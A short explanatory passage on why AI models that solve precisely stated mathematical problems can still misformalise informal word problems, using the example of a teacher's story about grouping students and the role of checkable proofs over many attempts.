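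But an open problem is usually stated precisely, in terms mathematicians have already agreed on, so much of the formalisation is done before the system starts. The teacher with distractible students has not done this work, and may not know that equal group sizes or unstated friendships could matter.

A low success rate can also be enough for proofs, because someone can check them. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one correct proof. The teacher, however, typically asks only once, and a program that checks the answer will not help if the program is based on the same misreading of the story.

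A model can therefore be excellent at solving formal problems and still formalise stories unreliably.
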